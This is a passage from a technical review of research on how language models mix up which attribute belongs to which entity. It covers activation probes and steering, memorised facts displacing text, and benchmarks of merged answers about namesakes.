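Simple pairing errors are rare in the stronger models on this task. Qwen2.5-14B, far from a leading model in 2026, was right 97.9% of the time with eight pairs, and 89.0% of the time on another version with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that the first stage of training to follow instructions cut OLMo-2-7B's errors from 194 to 58 in 400 questions. Among the models with enough errors to measure, the more accurate ones tended to have more errors in which the probe found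 the right task. It is unknown whether that trend continues in models that hardly ever fail.

### Pairings that change

These results cover facts stated once and never revised. When a later instruction replaced a pairing, or when a pairing applied only within one part of the text, the probe for Pythia-1.4B did little better than the baseline on questions the model answered incorrectly. Adding an explanation of the replacement rule to the prompt didn't help the model.

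Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a similar limit with boxes whose contents change. Their probes recovered a box's initial contents in 54% to 87% of cases, but its contents after the changes in at most 29%. Tang and colleagues likewise found no consistent record of all the boxes when they probed Llama 3.1 70B's activations at the final token. If models handle people the same way, a probe might recover where Lind used to work but miss his move to Bergen.

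### Whether the answer goes missing at the last step

Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a probe's success on wrong answers doesn't establish that the model had the right answer and dropped it at the last moment. A model scores each possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose the question is who moved, and Berg's score is always 0, while Lind's is −1 when Lind moved and −2 when Berg did. The model will always answer "Berg", yet you could always tell who moved from Lind's score. A probe on the activations could be right on every error even though the scores contain the same information.

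An experiment on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs per prompt, tested whether information is lost between the model's final activations and its scores for the 25 possible tasks. A classifier that used the activations was right on 14.0% of the errors, and one that used only the scores was right on 18.1%. A finer comparison of their predicted probabilities showed no clear difference. The experiment therefore gives no sign that information is lost, though each classifier had only 20 training examples per task.

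Both figures are close to the one in six expected from guessing, whereas *Legible Failures* reports 63.9% for the same model. That earlier probe used a middle layer, and its training and test questions had the same wording, while the follow-up used different wording for each. Such choices seem to affect a probe's score greatly, which makes comparisons between a probe and a model hard to interpret.

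### Using a probe to catch errors

When a probe's prediction differs from the model's answer, the answer is suspect. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, made negative when the two differed. They judged the score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

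The disagreement score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 on average (confidence interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence without the sign added almost nothing (0.003), because the probe often had high confidence in the right task when the model gave a wrong one.

But entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did about as well and requires no probe. The disagreement score was only 0.025 higher on average, with a confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078. On this evidence, training a probe only to detect errors is hard to justify, though a probe also provides a specific alternative answer.

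Probes also go out of date as the model changes. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through further training on code, the accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of a probe they retrained along the way fell only to 79.2%.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues next tried to correct the errors. When the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the residual stream h at the last token of the question and let the remaining layers run as usual:

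h → h + α‖h‖u

Here u is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for the model's answer to the average activation for the probe's answer. The researchers set α to 0.5, so the change was half as long as h. The method used no information about which answer was correct.

With six pairs per prompt, steering raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 0.168 on average. The table shows six of them.

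| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% |

Random changes of the same size corrected between 2% and 18% of the wrong answers, so the direction of the change matters. Steering does damage when the model was right and the probe was wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it spoiled more than a third of the correct answers, even though overall accuracy rose. In a profile of a real person, the higher accuracy may not justify these new errors.

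To test whether steering failed because the probe picked the wrong target or because the steering was too weak, the researchers also steered towards the correct answer. This fixed at least 88% of the errors in six of the eight models, but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so even a perfect probe would have fixed few of that model's errors at the chosen layer.

They also tried writing the probe's answer into the prompt before the question. Across six models, this raised accuracy by 0.205 on average, but it lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate of the six, by 0.053. Unlike labelling or separating the snippets, both methods require access to the model's activations. Both also depend on a probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples with 25 possible answers, and news prose has no such fixed list of answers.

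### Why other repairs failed

Two other groups had much less success. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to detect wrong answers. They then steered each model along a single direction that separated wrong answers from right ones. Steering at six strengths corrected no wrong answers in any model.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a medical hazard. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The best of the steering methods tried on this model corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Another method, which adjusted 20 internal features associated with hazards,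 changed none of the original detections or misses.

The gap between what the model's activations contained and what it wrote is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The researchers counted a hazard as flagged only if the reply contained certain keywords, and a better count raised the model's rate from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that only recognised whether a message was written for the study or came from a real patient would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

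The differences between the tasks go a long way towards explaining the different results.

| Study | Source of the right answer | Target of the steering | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | A list in the prompt | The probe's answer to that question | 10% to 67% |
| Roy and colleagues | Facts learned in training | "Correct" in general | None |
| Basu and colleagues | Medical judgement of a message | "Hazard detected" in general | 24% at best in Qwen2.5 7B |

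A direction that represents only whether an answer is correct doesn't identify which of thousands of possible answers to give, and trivia the model never learned can't be recovered. In the list task, the answer is in the prompt and the probe's output is a specific answer. A pairing error about Berg and Lind is closer to the list task because the snippet names both people. But nobody has run all these methods on the same task, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

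In Liang and colleagues' study of sketches, probes identified the relation between two shapes with scores between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Steering didn't reliably control those answers, but light fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs substantially improved all three models the researchers tried it on. A probe learns the task from labelled examples, while the model usually gets none, so some of the gap may reflect an unfamiliar task rather than knowledge that the model can't use.

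### Slots for the current and the previous person

The clearest evidence that a model can have information it doesn't use comes from Bogdan and Lindsey, who found a second copy of each character's traits in the activations of Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. The sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, without naming it. At the end of each sentence, they probed the model's activations for the traits of every character so far.

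Bogdan and Lindsey's probe consisted of several classifiers and a router that learned which of them to use for each character at each point. The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. One classifier specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. These two classifiers read almost unrelated directions in the activations, so the model represents the same trait differently depending on whether it belongs to the current character or the previous one.

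They then used patching and steering to find out what the model does with each slot:

- To answer who came after Alice in a list, the model uses the copy of Alice's information stored at the next character.
- To judge whether two neighbouring characters have opposite traits, it combines the prior-entity slot with the current one.
- To say whether anyone in the list is tall, it uses only the current-entity slot, just as it does when naming the tall character.

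When a sentence about Lind follows one about Berg, the activations at Lind's sentence would contain facts about both. The separation between the slots should help prevent a mix-up. If the model read the wrong slot, it would give Lind one of Berg's attributes, but the experiments didn't test whether this happens in natural errors.

Bogdan and Lindsey made 100 texts about Alice and Bob preparing and consuming food and drinks. They asked four questions about each text, and each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The sentences are hard because the model has to make two pairings at one word. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", nothing before "food" shows what either person is dealing with.

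Qwen3-32B was barely above that level. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, regularly gave wrong answers. Even 75% wouldn't count as success, because a model could reach it by keeping one of the two pairings at each word and guessing the other. The more capable model in each family did better, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable. No one appears to have published results for newer models.

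Most models were almost perfect when the same facts were given in separate sentences, and they also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name comes after the food. The difficulty therefore comes from the sentence's structure rather than the number of facts. However, Bogdan and Lindsey made the models answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing first can split the sentence in two and avoid the problem.

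## Training experiments: when learned associations replace the pairing in the text

Most of the experiments so far used invented pairs, so the models had learned nothing in training that could supply a competing answer. Real names, however, can have associations from training. Suppose a snippet says that the cardiologist Anna Berg won a hospital's research award, and the model is writing a sentence about her prizes. Attention brings in the award from the snippet, but the name may also activate an association in the model's weights with a famous prize won by a novelist called Anna Berg. Both raise the scores of possible next words. If the novelist appeared in thousands of training documents and the snippet mentions the award once, the model could attribute the novelist's prize to the cardiologist.

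### Training data that make role tracking unnecessary

A network may learn to track who has which role only if doing so improves its performance on the training data. Li and Webb tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on two separate tasks.

The main task used patterns rather than entities and attributes. The network received an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new sequence. The correct next token after "dog cat cat, sun hat" is "hat", because the example repeats its second token. The correct next token after "dog cat dog, sun hat" is "sun".

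Li and Webb tested whether a network represented roles A and B separately from the words that filled them. They swapped one role's average activation for the other's at the example's third token. A network with separate role representations should then give the answer that fits the opposite rule. They called the share of prompts where this happened the flip rate.

The researchers then made the tokens' roles predictable. In the most extreme version, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network could solve the task by memorising each token's role. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on new prompts that kept these roles, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. Networks with larger vocabularies still answered well, however predictable the roles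 had been in training, perhaps because the rule was easier to learn than thousands of separate roles.

More varied data also raised the flip rate when the roles weren't biased.

| What varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
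| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The first row is the least informative because networks trained on very few examples couldn't do the task on new prompts at all. The ten rules in the last row also used longer patterns (five tokens instead of three), so the number of rules may not explain the whole difference.

Low flip rates sometimes rose with more training. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A two-layer network took longer to learn the task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it had learned it. The larger network seems to have found a statistical shortcut that the smaller one couldn't use.

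The second task did involve entities and attributes. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the network had to answer "tall". Li and Webb swapped the binding IDs at the final name and measured how often the network gave the other person's attribute. This flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token kept the same role, entity or attribute, throughout training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with all larger vocabularies. A network without attention also reached 100%, so the variety of the data seems to matter more than the transformer design.

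Neither task directly shows an intrusion from training. The networks learned which role a token usually fills, but they never learned a fixed pair such as Anna Berg and her prize, so they had no memorised pair to substitute for the one in the text. Ordinary language also resembles the fully biased version of the second task, since "Berg" is nearly always a name and "cardiologist" nearly always an attribute, yet large models still develop binding IDs. The experiments do show that a network can be highly accurate on familiar data even when its mechanism for tracking pairings is weak.

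Two older studies address the competition between text and memory more directly. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that networks trained on heavily skewed data memorised the common classes but lost the ability to learn new ones from the prompt. Networks kept both abilities when the data followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent near 1, in which the tenth most common class appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Words in natural language roughly follow this distribution. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that models trained in the ordinary way on skewed data were poor at using context for rare tokens, and that making them temporarily forget some of what they had learned largely fixed this. Reading the snippets reliably may matter most for rare names, because the model has little other information about them.

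### When common facts displace rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied memorised pairs in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They use "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a question has such strong associations that the model ignores another part. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's training data and none of female ones.

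To control the imbalance, they trained existing models further on invented facts. For instance, ten events might take place in Dubai and an eleventh in Istanbul. If the model then answers "Dubai" for the eleventh, the common answer has displaced the rare one. The researchers divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model correctly gave the common answer, so that a model wouldn't seem resistant to the error just because it had learned little.

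| Model and question | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, location of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia-410M, time of an event | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Pythia-410M, location of an event | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

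Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposed a formula for these rates. With the other conditions fixed, the relative error rate R follows:

- R(P) = α log(P/P_c), where P is the number of common examples for each rare one.
- R(L) = β log(L/L_c), where L is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words.
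- R(S) = γ log(S/S_c), where S is the number of parameters in the model.

The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data, so each doubling of P should add the same amount, α log 2, to the error rate. The formulas, fitted on random tokens, predicted the error rates of models trained on natural-language questions with an average relative error of 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%.

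The relation is only approximate. In the first row of the table above, going from 25 to 50 common examples adds 8.4 percentage points, and going from 50 to 100 adds 11.7. The relation must also fail at high ratios, because a logarithm keeps rising while the share of wrong answers can't exceed 100%.

The length term may matter for namesakes. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un", although the word "singer" rules him out. It is the only word in the prompt that does. Similarly, a prompt about Anna Berg could repeat her name, nationality and city several times but mention only once that she is a cardiologist.

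The size term is less certain. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and measured overshadowing throughout. The rate often approached 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Larger models began to make these errors sooner but recovered sooner, so whether they look worse than smaller ones depends on when training stops. Larger datasets slowed the recovery. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining on enormous, varied data ends before the model has learned many rare facts properly.

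These experiments mostly test recall, with no snippet to supply the right answer. In one example from the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 made a misbinding error purely from memory when it credited a paper on scaling laws and model architectures to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. In another, a familiar pattern displaced a fact stated in the prompt. GPT-4o gave a cat no chance of being alive when a short prompt said that a dead cat had been placed in Schrödinger's box, but a 50% chance when a longer prompt surrounded the same fact with more detail. These single examples show that the error can happen but don't establish how often it does.

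### Altering the source text

A more direct test is to put an unexpected fact in the text and see whether the model reports it. In *Harmful Factuality* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise or rephrase them. They chose the substitutes either by adding random noise to an entity's embedding and picking the nearest word, which might turn Einstein into Bohr, or by asking GPT-4o for a plausible substitute of the same type.

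They counted an error when the summary contained the original entity but not its substitute. These rates look low because summaries leave out most of the entities in a text. The table therefore also gives a second rate, calculated only from cases where the summary contained the original, the substitute or both.

| Model | Nearest-word substitute, all cases | Nearest-word substitute, if named | GPT-4o's substitute, all cases | GPT-4o's substitute, if named |
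|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% | 3.54% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% | 2.53% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% | 2.11% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78% | 20% | 1.86% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19% | 1.51% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88% | 6% | 1.52% | 5% |

When GPT-4o mentioned an entity whose name had been altered, it restored the original name in about a third of cases if the substitute came from a nearest-word search, and in about a tenth with the other kind of substitute. The lower figure is probably closer to what happens in retrieval, because real snippets rarely contain words as odd as a nearest-word search can produce. Larger models restored the original more often than smaller ones from the same family. Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved the rate, which is consistent with the restored names coming from memory.

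Some of these errors may have come from the text. An appendix table suggests that the researchers altered only the first appearance of an entity that occurred several times, which would leave the original name later in the text. When they excluded repeated entities, GPT-4o's error rate on the first quarter of each text, with its own substitutes, fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. Part of that drop is because there were fewer entities to count, but the remaining errors are better evidence that the model was drawing on memory.

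An entity's position in the text also seems to matter less than the headline figures suggest. When GPT-4o summarised texts with nearest-word substitutes, it restored 11.81% of the altered entities from the first quarter of a text and 0.97% of those from the last. Among the altered entities that the summary named, it restored 41% and 21%. When GPT-4o rephrased the text instead, it restored 17.98% and 13.67% of all altered entities.

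Li and colleagues also looked at outputs that contained both the original and the substitute, which made up between 0.5% and 1.6% of cases in the main summary tests. They described three kinds of behaviour:

- In correction, the model contrasts the two, as in a reply that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain.
- In coreference mixing, it treats two names for one thing as two things, or confuses two things with the same name.
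- In conflation, it merges separate entities into one event. If the text says that one actor starred in a film and another won an award, the output might put both in an award-winning film.

Coreference mixing resembles an identity error and conflation resembles a pairing error, but the researchers didn't test what caused either. They had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each output showed each behaviour, from 0 to 5. For summaries with nearest-word substitutes, GPT-4.1's own outputs averaged 2.10 for correction, 1.07 for coreference mixing and 1.16 for conflation, while GPT-4o's averaged 0.99, 0.63 and 1.01. The scores don't show what share of errors had each cause, and they exclude outputs in which the original had completely replaced the substitute.

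### Do larger models trust the snippets less?

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often (a correlation of 0.53). This is partly because small models had memorised fewer of the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book tested, so they had no memorised answer to compete with the text.

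Model size alone didn't determine how often models gave memorised answers. Further training after pretraining lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-trained Ministral-3 models. Rewording the question alone changed the rate by up to 95 points in one model. An error rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model will behave in a different product.

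Fame had a less consistent effect than the overshadowing studies suggest. Of the 31 models, 17 gave memorised answers clearly more often for countries with more common names, but Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more data may know even the rarer countries well. An obscure cardiologist appears in training data much less often than any country, so this gives little reason to think that fame no longer matters for people. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often picked a famous wrong answer over a less famous right one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici.

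When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that supported it, every model became more likely to give the text's answer. This is encouraging for retrieval, because a good snippet is more like a passage than a bare claim. However, *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models relied more on memorised answers as the context grew longer. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between text and memory do little harm in tasks that need little knowledge and much more in tasks that depend on it. Copying Berg's job title from a snippet should therefore be safer than writing a full account of her career, where the model may fill gaps from memory.

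The namesake case differs from all these tests because the remembered fact belongs to a different person. A model that answers "Warsaw" contradicts the text but is right about Poland, whereas a model that gives the cardiologist a novelist's prize is wrong about the cardiologist. The experiments make it very plausible that memory can displace a pairing in the text, even in fairly large models, but they don't measure how often a famous namesake's facts end up in someone else's profile.

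### Telling an intrusion from a pairing error

A wrong attribute can be a pairing error only if it appears in the text the model received, so checking for it there is the most useful test. The novelist's prize appears in none of the four Oslo snippets, so it can't be a pairing error. Bergen does appear, as the place Lind moved to, so a pairing error is the natural explanation.

Li and colleagues' rule checks only that the output contains the original entity and not the substitute. To show an intrusion, a researcher would also have to check that the original was missing from the whole input, which for an agent includes the results of earlier searches. This check would have to cover paraphrases, translations and figures the model could have calculated. It would also have to use the text the model received rather than the original web page, which may contain sentences that the snippet left out.

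If the attribute is absent, the model either took it from another entity or made it up. Finding a novelist called Anna Berg who won that prize would suggest an intrusion. Running the same prompt several times with an invented name in place of Anna Berg would provide better evidence. If the prize no longer appears, the name probably triggered it.

Even if the attribute is in the text, the model could have drawn it from memory, since it may have learned in training that Lind moved to Bergen. Changing "Bergen" to "Tromsø" in the snippet would test this. If the profile then says Berg moved to Tromsø, the model must have taken the city from the text, but if it still says Bergen, the model probably took it from memory.

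The test can't distinguish a pairing error from an identity error, because the attribute is in the text in both cases. The result also depends on what the search returned. If the snippets had included a page about the novelist, her prize would have been in the text, and the same false sentence could have been an identity error.

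## Benchmarks: how often answers from several documents mix entities up

The experiments on activations and training show how a model can misbind, but not how often it does so when writing from several documents. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, don't provide that rate either, because they mark an answer right or wrong without recording whose attribute the model gave. Tests built on shared names come closest to measuring misbinding.

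### Biographies made of true sentences

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) introduced AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, a search retrieved five 100-word Wikipedia passages, which typically covered about two people with that name. A model then wrote a biography from the passages and cited them.

Researchers often grade such biographies with FActScore, which Min and colleagues proposed in 2023. It splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia:

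FActScore = supported facts / all facts

FActScore checks each fact separately, so it doesn't detect when the facts belong to different people. Llama-2-13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a man from American football with the same name. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography scored 100%.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps in the middle:

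1. Split the biography into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about one person.
3. Find the real person who best matches each group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page alone.

Suppose a reference source has full pages on two people named Anna Berg, a cardiologist and a property developer, and an assistant writes this profile: "Anna Berg is a consultant cardiologist in Oslo. She runs the heart-failure clinic and worked with Jonas Lind until last year. She has bought two warehouses on the waterfront, and the city fined her 400,000 kroner."

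| Fact | Supported by either woman's page | Supported by the cardiologist's page |
|---|---|---|
| She is a consultant cardiologist | Yes | Yes |
| She is in Oslo | Yes | Yes |
| She runs the heart-failure clinic | Yes | Yes |
| She worked with Lind until last year | Yes | Yes |
| She bought two warehouses | Yes | No |
| The city fined her | Yes | No |
| Score | 6/6 = 100% (FActScore) | 4/6 = 67% (D-FActScore) |

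A reader would take all six facts to be about one woman, and more of them fit the cardiologist than the developer. If the profile had explained that Oslo has two Anna Bergs and listed each woman's facts separately, the facts would form two groups and both scores would be 100%.

The difference between FActScore and D-FActScore reflects identity errors and intrusions from a namesake, but not pairing errors between people with different names. If the profile said that Berg moved to Bergen, both scores would fall, because no Anna Berg did. A made-up fellowship in Toronto would also lower both. The novelist's prize would pass FActScore if the source had a page on the novelist, but it would fail D-FActScore. One would have to check the retrieved passages to tell identity errors from intrusions.

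Three annotators graded 100 biographies from each of three models. The last column of this table shows the proportion of facts failing D-FActScore that were true of a namesake, calculated by dividing the gap by the share of facts that failed.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Failed facts that fit a namesake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points | 78% |
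| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points | 52% |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points | 76% |

When these models had passages about several people with the same name, at least half of their factual errors were misbinding. All three models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date. The proportions of errors that were misbinding are more interesting, because they suggest that a model can get much better at avoiding fabrication and still mix people up.

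Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but loses to it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the passages more faithfully, while Tulu was better at keeping the people separate. On average, Llama's biographies drew on 1.7 real people but seemed to a reader to describe only 1.0. ChatGPT's drew on 2.3 and seemed to describe 2.2.

Because D-FActScore is an average, it can make a serious error look small. Including another person's criminal conviction in a biography of 30 facts lowers the score by about three points, as much as a wrong middle name would. The average also doesn't show whether ChatGPT's gap of 6.2 points comes from a few badly mixed biographies or many slightly mixed ones.

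Citations don't solve the problem either. Citation recall, a common measure of citation quality, is based on whether the cited passages support each statement. It misses the same errors as FActScore, because a passage about the swimmer does support the swimmer's birth year.

Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version of D-FActScore, with GPT-3.5 grouping the facts and ChatGPT checking them. It ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did but detected much less mixing. Llama's gap shrank from 16.4 points to 8.9, and ChatGPT's from 6.2 to 2.4. Automatic graders of this kind probably underestimate misbinding.

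Llama-2-70B scored 86.4% on the automatic metric across all 500 names, barely above Llama-2-13B's 86.0%. The larger model included more people in its biographies but did not separate them properly.

When the passages covered several people but a model wrote about only one, fame made surprisingly little difference to which one it chose. The model chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views only 45% to 55% of the time, about what chance would give with two candidates. Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, though, so the result may not hold when one person is famous and another is too obscure to have a page.

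### Merged answers to short questions

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) uses short questions, which are easier to grade than biographies. It has 36,098 of them, generated from Wikipedia passages about different entities with the same name, including people, places, buildings and albums. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph Grundy served from 1929 to 1930.

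A complete answer names both men and gives each his own dates. The researchers sort the rest into four types:

- A partial answer gives Felix Grundy's dates under his full name and leaves out Joseph.
- An ambiguous answer gives one set of dates for "Senator Grundy" and doesn't identify which senator it means.
- A merged answer gives several sets of dates without saying whose they are. Llama-2-7B produced one senator who served in 1929 and 1930 "and again" from 1829.
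- In the last type, the model gives no answer.

The table shows how often five models gave each type of answer when every passage in the prompt was relevant.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
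| Llama-2-13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |

The share of complete answers ranged from 7% to 39%, but the share of merged answers was close to a fifth for every model, so the models differed mostly in how much they left out. Merged answers made up 34% of GPT-4's incomplete answers and 22% of GPT-3.5's. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut GPT-4's share of merged answers to 12.8% but had almost no effect on the other four models.

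An answer classified as merged may contain no false statement about anyone, because the researchers used a program that looks for words that distinguish one entity from another, such as "Felix". The program also counts an answer as merged if it correctly names one senator and then gives the other's dates without his first name. On 500 outputs, the program agreed well with a human annotator (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

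Ambiguous answers can also hide misbinding. Suppose a user asks about Anna Berg the cardiologist, and the model replies that Anna Berg paid a fine, when it was a different Anna Berg who paid it. The reply looks like an ambiguous answer, but it is false of the cardiologist. AmbigDocs can't detect this error because its questions never specify which entity they are about.

One of the paper's metrics would wrongly reward an answer that named both senators but swapped their dates. According to a footnote, the researchers inspected 600 outputs by hand and found no such swap. If they would have noticed every one, the true rate is probably below 0.5% of answers (with zero cases in n, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the outputs named only one entity and so had nothing to swap. Still, the errors seem to have come mostly from a failure to mark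 the entities as separate, since models rarely mixed up the attributes once they had named both.

GPT-4 recovered 86% of the words in the correct answers when it had only one passage, compared with 63% when it had passages about several namesakes. GPT-3.5 fell from 80% to 39%. Much of that drop came from leaving entities out, so it doesn't measure how often answers mixed entities up.

Both benchmarks attached the Wikipedia title to every passage, and the title often includes a label such as "swimmer" or "Connecticut". The models still merged the entities despite having this distinguishing detail. The snippet about the Oslo fine has no such label, so snippets like it would probably cause more errors than these tests found.

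### Adding falsehoods to the mix

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a harder version of AmbigDocs. Each of its 500 questions comes with 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. The others are irrelevant or contain a falsehood, which the researchers planted by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved document with a plausible wrong one.

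A model asked when Michael Jordan was born might find three dates in its sources. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor, and a third gives 1998 for the basketball player. The model should report the first two dates and drop the third, so it has to work out which disagreements arise because the documents describe different people and which arise from an error about one person. A system that always picks the best-supported answer would leave out one of the two people. The same problem comes up whenever two snippets about Anna Berg disagree.

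The number of documents supporting each valid answer also varies, from one to three. All the standard methods did worse as these numbers became more uneven. The same problem could realistically affect the Oslo profile, because a developer who buys warehouses and pays fines may well get more press than a cardiologist.

The best standard system used Llama-3.3-70B and reached an exact-match score of only 32.60 out of 100. A model can fail a question by omitting the professor, by accepting the incorrect year 1998, or by giving the professor's birth year to the basketball player. All three failures lower the score equally, so it doesn't show how common misbinding was.

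*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen2.5) on RAMDocs for a different task, finding conflicts among its snippets. When the models judged a whole set directly, they tended to discard too many snippets. A method that located the conflicts step by step kept more of the useful ones. The paper defines a conflict as snippets with incompatible answers or inconsistent evidence for the same question. By that definition, snippets giving the birth years of the two real Michael Jordans seem to count as a conflict, although both years are correct.

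No one appears to have published how often the strongest models of 2026 merge different entities in their answers. The closest recent results come from Yang and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a thousand cases involving shared names. But they measured how evenly an answer drew on each text, and an answer can draw evenly on two texts while treating two people as one.

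### Questions about hundreds of entities

Many real tasks, such as comparing companies or counting prizewinners, involve entities with different names. Identity errors should be rarer in these tasks because the names differ, and pairing errors should be more likely because the entities have the same types of attribute.

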